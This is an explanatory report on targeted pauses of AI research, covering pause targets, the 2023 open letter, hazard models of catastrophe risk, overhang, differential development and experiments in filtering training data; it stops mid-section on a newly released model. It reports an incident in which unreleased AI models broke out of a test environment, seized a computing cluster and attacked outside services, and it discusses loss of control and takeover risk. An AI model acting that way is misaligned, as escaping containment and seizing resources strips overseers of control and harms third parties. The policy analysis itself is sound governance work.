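# Pausing one area of AI research: effects on risk and conditions for enforcement

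## What a targeted pause is

A targeted pause is a temporary stop to work on one named AI capability, training method or use, while other AI work continues. A general pause stops all work that makes the most capable AI systems more capable. The best-known call for a pause, an open letter of March 2023, called for something close to a general pause. By 2026 much of the debate was about narrower pauses, especially a pause on using AI systems to build better ones.

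People who favour a pause in AI research mostly want more time for safety work. They think companies improve AI models (programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules) faster than anyone works out how to align them, which means making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. But researchers learn a good deal about safety by studying new and stronger models, so a pause may delay safety work as well as the danger. A targeted pause is an attempt to gain time with less delay to safety work, by stopping only the research that looks most dangerous.

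### Four things a pause can stop

A pause can stop one use of a technology while development continues. If a city council forbids its police to run face recognition on street cameras, phone makers still buy the software and engineers still improve it. The European Union's AI Act also regulates uses, which it sorts by risk. David Manheim's *What's in a Pause?* (2023) suggested sorting future models similarly, into those that governments ban, those that need approval and those that anyone may deploy.

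A pause can also stop the development of a capability, such as finding flaws in software that an attacker could exploit. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did something close to this in August 2026, when it kept many jobs involving its Astra models on hold because it judged that they might have a critical level of cyber capability. Capability areas, or groups of related abilities such as computer vision, are hard to separate because work in one can cause progress in another, an effect called spillover. For example, systems that write working code also help people create malware, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers. Experiments are needed to find out whether anyone can hold back a system's ability to help create malware and keep its ability to write code.

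A targeted pause can also apply to a training method, such as reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful actions. OpenAI counted large reinforcement learning runs on frontier models (the most capable general models at a given time) among its riskiest work. It reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused such training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

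The remaining target is a process, and the one that matters most in 2026 is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. Some people expect this to end in recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each generation of AI speeds up the making of the next. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) records an earlier proposal by scientists from several countries that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval. How much such a rule would stop depends heavily on how the process is defined. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development. Under that definition, a programmer at an AI company who lets a chatbot fix a bug is already automating AI research, so anyone who wants to pause the process has to specify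 how much automation to allow.

These targets overlap in practice. Suppose an engineer has AI agents run experiments that use reinforcement learning to make a model better at finding flaws. Banning any one of the process, the method or the capability would stop the project, but each ban would affect a very different group of other people.

### How developers make a frontier model

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning an immense number of examples from across the internet, and they can filter out material that contains dangerous knowledge. A pause on a capability could apply at this first stage, by keeping certain subjects out of the training set.

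Pretraining comes next. The model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Developers feed it the data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The chips and machine time used to train and run AI models are called compute. Because pretraining needs so much compute at once, rules on access to chips affect this stage most.

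Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any task. In post-training, developers refine it with examples of the work they want and with reinforcement learning. The rewards may be based on people's preferences or on a check with a definite answer, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right. Developers typically alternate between this training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. A pause on a training method would apply at this stage, and so could a pause on a capability, triggered by a test score.

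Developers then combine the model with other software, such as filters that block harmful requests or tools that let it browse the web and act as an agent. They may deploy the result internally, for their own staff, or externally, for customers. Running a trained model, whether for customers or for research, is called inference.

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, gains in ability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. A pause that limited the size of pretraining runs would have caught most of the progress of 2022 but would miss much of the progress since.

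### Stopping research, training or release

Most proposals would pause only some of these stages. Pauses on research (trying out new ideas and methods), training (making a new and stronger model) and release (giving outsiders access to the model) affect different risks, so it helps to distinguish them.

Misuse is the risk that people use AI to do harm, for example to attack computers or to get help with a biological weapon. Stopping a model's release directly reduces this risk, since outsiders cannot easily misuse a model they cannot reach, though thieves might still steal the weights. It works best before the first release. A company cannot recall a model's weights once it publishes them, and anyone who downloads them can more easily remove the safeguards.

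Accidents are failures that nobody intended, such as invented facts, faulty code, bad advice, or an agent that acts before a person can step in. Stopping a model's release prevents these failures among customers, but the developer also learns less about how the model fails, because tests before deployment do not reliably predict how a system will behave in real use.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Stopping the release of models does little to reduce this risk. In July 2026, copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, described the incident in its August 2026 recommendations on automated AI research.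 People did regain control. Stopping training, or the internal use of the trained models, would have made a difference, but a ban on release would not have, because no customer had access to the models.

Another risk is concentration of power, where a company or government gains a large advantage over everyone else because it has stronger AI. IFP worries about a growing gap between the models a leading company runs internally and the ones it offers to the public. Pausing only the release of models would widen that gap.

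Pausing research could in principle address all these risks, because a method can't cause harm if nobody invents it. It is also the bluntest kind of pause, because much safety work is research on the same models and ideas can spread through conversation. Manheim's moratorium would have exempted academic research on existing models and any safety research that did not involve building dangerous systems.

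Automated AI research fits none of the three neatly. A company can run thousands of copies of a model as researchers after it has finished training the model, even if it has no plans to release it. A pause would have to stop ordinary inference on the company's own machines.

### The 2023 open letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors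 would check. By early May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

The letter said it did not call for "a pause on AI development in general", and in one sense this was true. Products already on sale could stay there, work on smaller models could continue, and only a handful of companies could train anything bigger than GPT-4 anyway. But for those companies the pause was general, because it covered any model more powerful than GPT-4 overall, whether the extra power was in chemistry, chess or cyberattacks. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It also acknowledged that the governance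 measures the Institute hoped for would take longer than six months.

No company paused. Six months on, work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead", Axios reported in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), although the debate had deepened public unease. After a year, Anthony Aguirre (2024) concluded in *The Pause Letter*, written for the Institute, that the companies had if anything sped up. He could cite a US executive order that directed developers to share safety test results, a declaration that 28 countries signed at a summit in Britain, and the EU's AI Act. None of these stopped a training run, and it is hard to know how much of this government activity would have happened without the letter.

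Even people who shared the fear behind the letter criticised its design. When a group of them debated pausing AI in September 2023, the organisers could not find a participant to argue for the six-month version, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's review of the debate. Most participants thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway, so the pause might stop nothing. If it did stop something, chips would keep improving in the meantime, leaving companies with a compute overhang, meaning compute that accumulates during a pause and allows faster progress afterwards. Progress would then come in one large jump instead of gradually. The most careful companies would also be the most likely to comply, and would lose ground to the rest.

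The participants did see a benefit in extra months for alignment research. But that research goes better with advanced models to experiment on, so some of them preferred a pause just before dangerous AI arrives, or one triggered by a model's test results. Both ideas tie the pause to a particular danger instead of a date, which makes them partly targeted.

### Why the targets narrowed

By 2026 the 2023 line was of little use, because frontier models had long since passed GPT-4 and training compute had become a weaker guide to ability as developers got more out of post-training. Nora Belrose, a critic of pausing who took part in the 2023 debate, had also warned that companies would find legal ways around any definition of a "frontier" model, for instance by building models that used fewer parameters more efficiently.

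The larger change was in what people feared. In June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, warned that AI systems might be close to designing and building their own successors with little human input, and that people could lose control as a result. Scientific American quoted the company as wanting the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". That wording is as broad as anything in 2023, but the reason behind it is a single process, AI systems building their successors. IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards automation. It reported that the length of software tasks models can complete, measured by how long people take to do them, was doubling about every seven months, and that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expected fully automated AI research by 2028. IFP considered it much less well understood how much this would speed up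 AI overall and how dangerous that would be.

The other reason for a targeted pause was that a general pause gives up benefits, such as new medicines and economic growth, along with risks. IFP argued for slowing only the automated research that crosses a danger threshold, and for moving the freed compute and staff to customers, new applications and safety work. By then, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The companies preferred the word "pacing", and in August neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

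Some critics see this as a repeat of an old argument. The Internet Governance Project, in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), pointed out that AI had spread for three years since the first letter and that "humans are still around". This is a fair response to the more lurid warnings of 2023, but it is less relevant to loss of control over stronger models, and the OpenAI break-out came a month after the article.

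Broad demands have also continued. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. A year later the institute co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials urged states to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would limit one use of AI.

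### Two questions about any targeted pause

Researchers who model whether stopping one area lowers total risk start from a hazard, the chance of a catastrophe in the coming month if there has been none so far. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11 percent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) splits the hazard into two parts. State hazard comes from the models people already run at a given level of ability, and it builds up with every month they stay in use. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger model, because nobody can be sure beforehand how the new one will behave. A pause delays the next step and extends the time spent at the current level. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that if compute does not grow and nobody learns anything during the wait, the pause only adds exposure.

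A targeted pause stops only one area of research, so people, money and compute move from that area to others, or to other developers. Whether this displacement lowers total risk depends partly on where they go, which could be safety research or something more dangerous than the paused work.

Manheim judged in 2023 that nobody could monitor an immediate temporary pause, let alone enforce it, and that a halt by a single company or country would not be credible without assurances and would favour the least responsible developers. A narrower pause is easier to agree on in one way, since each party gives up less, but it is harder to check. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but serving customers, training a model and running automated experiments can look much alike from the outside. Checking may therefore require inside access, and one proposal is an embedded evaluator, an outside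 assessor with the access of an employee inside an AI company.

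## Theory: when stopping one area lowers or raises total risk

Nobody has paused frontier AI for long enough to see what that does to the chance of a catastrophe, so the arguments rely on models. One of the most explicit, in the economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, covers a general pause at a single laboratory. Modeling a pause on one area requires further assumptions.

### How the model works

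Gan's laboratory owns a stock of compute that doubles every six months. At full speed, it gives 45 percent of the compute to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research.

Capability research raises an index from 0, where AI has just fully automated software engineering, to 1, where it outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task. The lab needs four times as much compute to go twice as fast. Better models also speed up the research, because AI does part of it. With the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at 1 as at 0. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1, and it covers the upper half in the last three.

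Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, about how to align models, see inside them and test them. Gan's model multiplies every later hazard by e^(−S), so adding about 0.69 to S halves later hazard. In the main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share of compute cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent. A lab that moved all its compute into safety research, 20 times the usual share, would add to S only 2.74 times as fast.

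These pieces give the hazard at any moment:

hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly state hazard of the model in use. The step hazard is k × v, where k is the danger of each unit of new capability and v is the speed at which capability rises. A pause sets v to zero and leaves only the state hazard. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months. If nobody learns anything in the extra time, the total step hazard stays the same and the total state hazard grows.

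Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of a catastrophe during that period is then 1 − e^(−H). This probability is close to H when H is small but falls further below it as H grows, because a catastrophe can happen only once. An H of 1.386, the value at full speed in the scenario, gives a probability of 75 percent, and doubling H raises it only to 94 percent.

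### Why a pause has to teach something

Suppose the laboratory pauses capability research for the first 12 months, then follows its original path a year late. If the safety researchers learn nothing in that year, the first model's state hazard of 0.00235 a month adds 0.028 to H. The harm is small only because the first model is fairly safe. By the end of the 18 months, the state hazard is about 0.6 a month, and pausing for one month at that level would carry a 45 percent chance of catastrophe.

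If the researchers do learn, each month of waiting lowers H by about m × A − w, where m is the knowledge they gain in the month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of the model in use. At the start of the scenario, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. A 12-month pause lowers H from 1.386 to 0.511 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent.

The 40 percent is an input, though. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that a strict regime of outside safety assessment would cut the risk to about that level. Gan then set the productivity of safety research at 8.3 percent to reproduce that figure.

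Under the formula, waiting becomes less worthwhile as the lab advances, because less danger remains ahead and the model in use becomes more dangerous. In the scenario, a month of waiting is no longer worthwhile from month 15.9 onward.

All this assumes that compute stays constant during the pause. If compute keeps growing, a pause can lower risk even if nothing is learned during it. After a year the lab has four times as much compute, so once the lab resumes research, it passes through every later level faster and spends less time with each dangerous model. Gan estimates that a pause at the start avoids 0.201 of hazard in this way and adds 0.028 through waiting, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after month 12.8 still raises risk.

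This result assumes that a step is equally dangerous whether the lab takes it quickly or slowly. If rushed steps are more dangerous, the faster catch-up adds risk.

### Learning first and catching up afterwards

Under Gan's learn-then-replay policy, the lab puts all its compute into safety research for 12 months and does not advance capability. It then follows the development path it would have taken, a year late and at the same pace. Because compute has quadrupled by then, keeping that pace takes an eighth of it instead of half. The rest goes to safety research. Customers get nothing until month 30.

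The policy must meet two conditions. Total hazard must never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three leading companies, and no milestone may arrive more than a year late, since a rival could catch up in about that time. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. With all compute on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months, and 30 months are available before the deadline. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as in the scenario, no policy can meet both conditions. Learn-then-replay can meet them if productivity is at least 69 percent of the scenario's.

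At 69 percent, it leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years, and all of the value over the first two. A regulator certain of the scenario's full productivity could choose a version with 7.5 months of learning, which reduces the five-year loss to 4.1 percent and also leaves about 8 percent risk.

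These numbers rest on judgment, not measurement. The 18 months, the 75 and 40 percent, the three companies and the one-year lead all come from the AI Futures Project, and the even split between state and step hazard is Gan's assumption. Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Samotsvety, another forecasting group, put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median answers in surveys of AI researchers were 5 to 10 percent. When Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent and lowered the ceiling in proportion, the productivity that safety research needs did not change.

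A more serious weakness is the assumption that lessons from an early, weak model still protect people from a much stronger one. If half of those lessons go out of date, learn-then-replay fails even at the scenario's full productivity.

### From a general pause to one area

Gan's model has a single frontier, so it cannot represent a lab that stops work in one area and continues in the others. The simplest extension splits the cumulative hazard into the part from that area and the part from everything else.

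Suppose, for illustration, that all AI work carries 100 units of hazard and one area carries 20 of them. Halting that area leaves 80. But its people, money and compute move to other areas, and if this raises the hazard of those areas by 25 percent, the total returns to 100.

An area's work can also reduce other hazards. Work on finding software flaws, for example, helps attackers, but it also lets defenders repair the flaws first. If the paused area's work had been cutting the other hazards by 10 percent, the 80 units already include that benefit, and without the work they rise to 88.9. Displacement then has to raise them by only 12.5 percent to bring the total back to 100.

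More generally, let a be the area's share of the total danger and p the proportion by which its work had been reducing the rest. The pause leaves the total danger unchanged when displacement raises the other hazards by a proportion of (1 − p)/(1 − a) − 1.

| Hazard in the paused area (of 100) | Break-even rise in the rest, if the area gave no protection | Break-even rise, if it had cut the rest by 10 percent |
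|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 percent | None: the total rises to 105.6 with no displacement at all |
| 20 | 25 percent | 12.5 percent |
| 60 | 150 percent | 125 percent |

Pausing an area that accounts for most of the danger can lower total risk even if many of its resources move to other areas. An area that accounts for little of the danger is a poor candidate for a pause unless it provides almost no protection and its resources move somewhere harmless. Nobody knows how much of the danger each area accounts for, and people who disagree about a particular pause are often disagreeing about this.

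How much a successful halt lowers the percentage risk also depends on how dangerous AI is overall. If the 100 units stand for a 75 percent risk, removing 20 of them lowers the risk to 67 percent. If they stand for a 10 percent risk, it falls to 8.1 percent.

The example overstates the benefit of the pause, because stopping research in an area ends its step hazard but not the state hazard of models already in use. If half of the 20 units are state hazard, a research halt leaves 90 units, and displacement of 11 percent cancels the gain. To remove the other 10 units, a rule would also have to stop people from using the existing models.

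Automated AI research doesn't fit the example well, because it speeds up work in every other area. Pausing it would be closer to a general slowdown, with the same steps spread over more months. Gan examined a similar rule, which makes a lab do its research with older models. Across ten versions of the safety technology, the rule's effect on the probability of catastrophe ranged from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall. Such late delays help when safety research becomes more productive as models or compute improve, or when the danger continues after capabilities stop rising.

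### Where the people and compute go

The effect of a 12-month pause depends on what a lab does with the freed compute. In Gan's scenario, risk falls from 75 to 15 percent if the compute goes into safety research, and to 40 percent if safety research continues at its usual pace. Applying the same formula to a lab that gives all its compute to customers, including the safety researchers' share, yields a risk of about 57 percent. That lab's safety knowledge still grows at half the usual speed, because Gan assumes that half of the growth needs no dedicated compute. Some of it might come from studying models in use, for example.

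Under a targeted pause, resources can also move into the areas still open. As a rough estimate, suppose the paused area used a fifth of a lab's research compute and all of it moves to the other areas. They then have 25 percent more compute, and with Gan's diminishing returns they advance about 12 percent faster. If state and step hazard are equal, their total hazard rises by about 6 percent at first, far below the 25 percent that would cancel the gain in the example. But the rise would soon exceed 6 percent, because the open areas would reach more dangerous levels sooner, and in Gan's scenario the monthly hazard grows about 250-fold over the climb.

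Work can also leave the laboratory altogether. In the companion paper *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader that pauses alone is overtaken by its follower after about 12 months, but the model assumes a 12-month catch-up time. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), lists 14 ways a pause could do harm, several of which involve displacement. Research might go underground, or to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. A pause that exempted national security might push work into military programmes, which are less open and perhaps less competent at alignment.

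Anders Sandberg describes a precedent in *Differential Technology Development*. After governments banned many recreational drugs, scientific research on them fell drastically, while criminals went on inventing new substances and better production methods. Scientists usually work in the open and need funding and good standing, so a ban affects them much more than it affects people who already break the law. If the same holds for AI, a pause could remove the more careful researchers from an area first.

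Sandberg compared a range of attempts to restrict technologies, and none was fully effective. Bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people have strong reasons to want the technology and can develop it in small, cheap facilities that are hard to monitor. By this standard, a pause on huge training runs should work better than a pause on small image-recognition models.

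### What happens when the pause ends

The example above counts only the hazard during the pause. Researchers still have to take the postponed steps when the pause ends, and the hazard from those steps returns unless someone has learned to make them safer. People who worry about compute overhang think it could be larger than before.

Critics of the 2023 letter predicted that capability would jump after the pause until it was back near the old trend. Safety researchers would then have less time with each generation of models, and society would have less time to adapt, than if capability had risen steadily.

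AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for this pattern in the history of other technologies. It covered several hundred graphs from two data collections, one with 135 entries and the other with 21 case studies. A match needed a clear trend, then a halt with an outside cause such as a law or a war, then rapid growth that came from better inputs.

Only the land speed record came close. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war turned industry to other work, and did not resume in earnest until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. Speeds then rose extremely fast for two years without quite reaching the old trend. Optical cables and particle accelerators also showed pauses followed by rapid growth, but those pauses came from technical difficulties with the existing designs.

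AI Impacts suggested some reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and temporary bans tend to last. A ban also reduces the excitement that attracts investors and students, and researchers who have left a field are slow to come back. A ban on AI would also remove one of the largest groups of buyers of advanced chips, so chips would improve more slowly.

One reply to AI Impacts was that AI may be different because compute may be its main bottleneck. In most technologies, progress depends on research into the technology itself, which a pause stops, but compute would keep getting cheaper during a pause on AI. Existing hardware can also have a lot of unused potential. In chess, according to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish running on a 1994 personal computer chip plays as well as the supercomputer that beat the world champion in 1997. So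 if a pause stops training runs but algorithms keep improving, AI developers could make a jump afterwards even with the chips they already own.

The naval treaties between the world wars, which restricted battleships, are a weak example of overhang, because the Second World War explains most of the later growth in the US carrier fleet. Readers on the forum LessWrong suggested the example while discussing *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. One calculated that the carrier fleet grew about eightfold during the war, after years in which aircraft had improved while few ships were built. The person who wrote the post replied that the available tonnage data were unreliable, in places by a factor of ten, and that the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation. Another reader added that a war with Japan would have produced many ships with or without treaties.

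The historical search is fairly good evidence against a large jump after a general pause, although few of its cases involved a ban that was later fully lifted. It is less reassuring about a targeted pause. The land speed record stalled while work on engines continued elsewhere, then jumped once cars used the better engines. If governments paused one area of AI, the rest of the field would still buy chips and improve general models, so the paused area could gain years of progress from work done elsewhere as soon as the pause ended. But the jump would be confined to that area, and other areas would use the compute in the meantime.

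Automated AI research is again the exception. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a related danger: if the hardware to run many powerful systems exists before the software does, many copies of the first such system can run almost at once. Similarly, after a pause on automated research, a company could switch all its chips to running AI researchers.

A rule for restarting can reduce the problem. In learn-then-replay, the lab has four times the compute after a year, but its capabilities grow no faster than before because it limits the share of compute it uses for capability research. Somebody therefore has to enforce the limit after the pause as well as during it.

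### Choosing which technology comes first

In the land speed case, the order of inventions decided how fast cars improved once work on them resumed. Some theorists want to influence the order in which technologies are developed by holding back dangerous ones and speeding up those that make people safer. This is called differential technological development, a term Nielsen (2024) traces to a 2002 paper by Bostrom.

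Changing the order in which technologies arrive is attractive partly because bans are imperfect. Bostrom has conjectured that unless scientific work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is technically possible. If so, a ban can only delay a dangerous technology, but the delay may still be valuable if a protective technology arrives first. Sandberg imagines a history in which people invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, which would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. When one technology reduces the risks of another, the reverse is not always true. According to Bostrom's 2002 paper, quoted in *Differential technological development*, having nanotechnology first would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence.

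Some protective technologies modify the dangerous technology, as carbon capture does for a fossil-fuel power plant. Others defend against it, or replace it with something less risky, as low-emission energy does for fossil fuels. In *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), Sandbrink and colleagues use climate policy as their main precedent and propose extending the approach to AI and synthetic biology. The approach requires foreseeing what a technology will do and changing when it arrives, and they conclude that both are sometimes possible. In an earlier working paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), they also argued that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology.

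Displacement can therefore be useful in a targeted pause. In the example with 20 and 80 units, if the people who leave the paused area cut the remaining hazards by 10 percent, the total falls from 80 to 72. A government that also pays for protective work gets more safety from the same pause than one that does not direct where the resources go.

Critics reply that it is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Protection may depend on first developing the dangerous technology, in which case slowing that technology also slows the protection. For example, one argument for racing ahead with AI is that slowing it would also slow alignment research, partly because stronger systems may come to do some of that research themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents this argument but rejects racing.

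It is also hard to foresee which technologies to stop. Sandberg cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people rarely notice a technology while they could still influence it most. Another view is that societies should aim for faster growth in general instead of trying to pick technologies.

These are real difficulties, and most of the favourable examples outside climate policy are counterfactual histories. The objections are strongest for broad fields and early research, and weaker where the dangerous and protective uses are already visible and funders can pay for one without the other.

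### When to pause

Waiting also has drawbacks, because an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might prevent deaths and disasters that have nothing to do with AI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that each year of alignment research lowers the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, from a starting level of 50 percent. The existential risk from asteroids and other natural dangers is about 0.0001 percent a year. On those numbers, delay is clearly worthwhile if natural dangers are the only other risk. It would stop being worthwhile if a year without superintelligence added more than about one percentage point of other risk, for instance from engineered pandemics. Damon Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a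 few percent.

Bostrom considers only what is best for people alive today. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by ending ageing. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it increases their average remaining years if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

When safety improves over time in the model, waiting is often worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years. The best wait is longest when safety work progresses fairly slowly, because fast progress soon removes the danger and very slow progress leaves little to wait for.

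Bostrom then divides the time into phases. Before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broadly human-level abilities), safety researchers can study only its predecessors, and safety progress is moderate. Once the system exists, they can probe it directly and use it to help with their research. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year after that, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also shows that it is better to end the pause based on test results than on a date fixed in advance.

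Gan's results give this late pause only limited support. In the basic scenario, pausing at the start is best. The best time to pause moves to month 9.2 only if safety research becomes three times as productive over the climb and half of the early knowledge also fades. Even then, waiting cuts catastrophe risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 without waiting. If monthly danger must also stay below a ceiling, a late pause may begin after the lab has already exceeded it.

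The strength of Bostrom's argument also depends on which area is paused. Much of the harm he counts is delay to medicine, and a pause on AI research into finding software flaws would delay few cures. A pause on automated AI research might delay nearly all the benefits he describes, so it would have to reduce risk more to be worthwhile.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole approach. He argues that Bostrom leaves out future generations, which were central to Bostrom's earlier work, and treats people as if they cared almost only about their own well-being. Häggström thinks most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, but Bostrom does not discuss consent.

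Bostrom said that he had set aside the question of which timing would minimise existential risk in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and he advised readers of the online version not to fixate on the specific numbers. His tables count only existing people, and he wrote in the comments on the paper that he would not argue that this is the correct stance. Anyone who gives weight to future generations should therefore want longer pauses than the tables recommend. He also found that it could be best to wait much longer if medicine found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence. His claim that safety research speeds up once the real system exists does not depend on whose lives count.

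## Experiments: can one capability be held back alone?

A targeted pause assumes that people can stop one capability from improving while the others continue to improve. Nobody has run a controlled test of this on a whole field, but researchers have run smaller tests in which they leave one subject out of a model's training and then measure what the model can still do.

Developers can also train a model normally, then teach it to refuse certain requests or try to erase the unwanted skill. Neither method lasts if the weights are public, because a little further training usually brings the skill back. Changing the training data is a better test of whether a developer can keep a capability out.

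### Removing biology from the training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch on different versions of the same data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the network's weights) and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted some of the models to lack any knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They measured this knowledge indirectly, using a public multiple-choice test on related subjects such as the genetics of viruses.

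Their filter had two steps. In the first, a simple program searched every training document for technical terms, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects. More than 90 percent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. In the second step, a small classifier could read the flagged documents and decide which were really about the unwanted subjects. For the main part of the training, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document, 8.4 percent of the total. They tried the classifier only on the more specialised text at the end of training, where it cut the deletions from 9.4 to 5.0 percent. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computation as the training.

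Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original test, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In the hardest version of the test, where a model judges each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models with the best safeguards added after training. The filtered models showed no measurable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

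The gap was also fairly durable. When the researchers tried to train the missing knowledge back in, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is still not much retraining, and they think an outsider's main obstacle would be finding good enough training text. The filtered models could still find an answer in a passage they were given, so a search tool may undo part of the benefit.

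Filtering does not work on everything. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and got models that were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a developer can find and remove them, but rudeness needs no special knowledge and a model can pick it up almost anywhere.

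### Removing single words

Deleting whole documents discards harmless text, because a document about farming may contain only two sentences about disease. Models also learn from such fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French in 2019 from scraps of French in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document.

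The experiments used models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too small for any dangerous ability to appear. The aim was to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the more thorough version of the method replaced each one with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they filtered out whole documents instead of tokens, the figure was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exam questions, and its answers to ordinary health questions were about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Filtering made the model slightly worse at biology but not at other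 sciences or the humanities.

The filter also worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging for its use on frontier models. But the largest model tested had only 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from material it looks up while it works. Their classifier also learned from labels supplied by much stronger models than the ones they were training, and a company building the world's strongest model would have no stronger one to supply the labels.

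They also point out that the classifier recognises text about a subject, but the text that makes a model good at something may be about a different subject. This problem matters more for skills than for facts.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Released in October 2026, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly 1,500 times as many as Rathi and Radford's largest model, and anyone can download its weights. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields.

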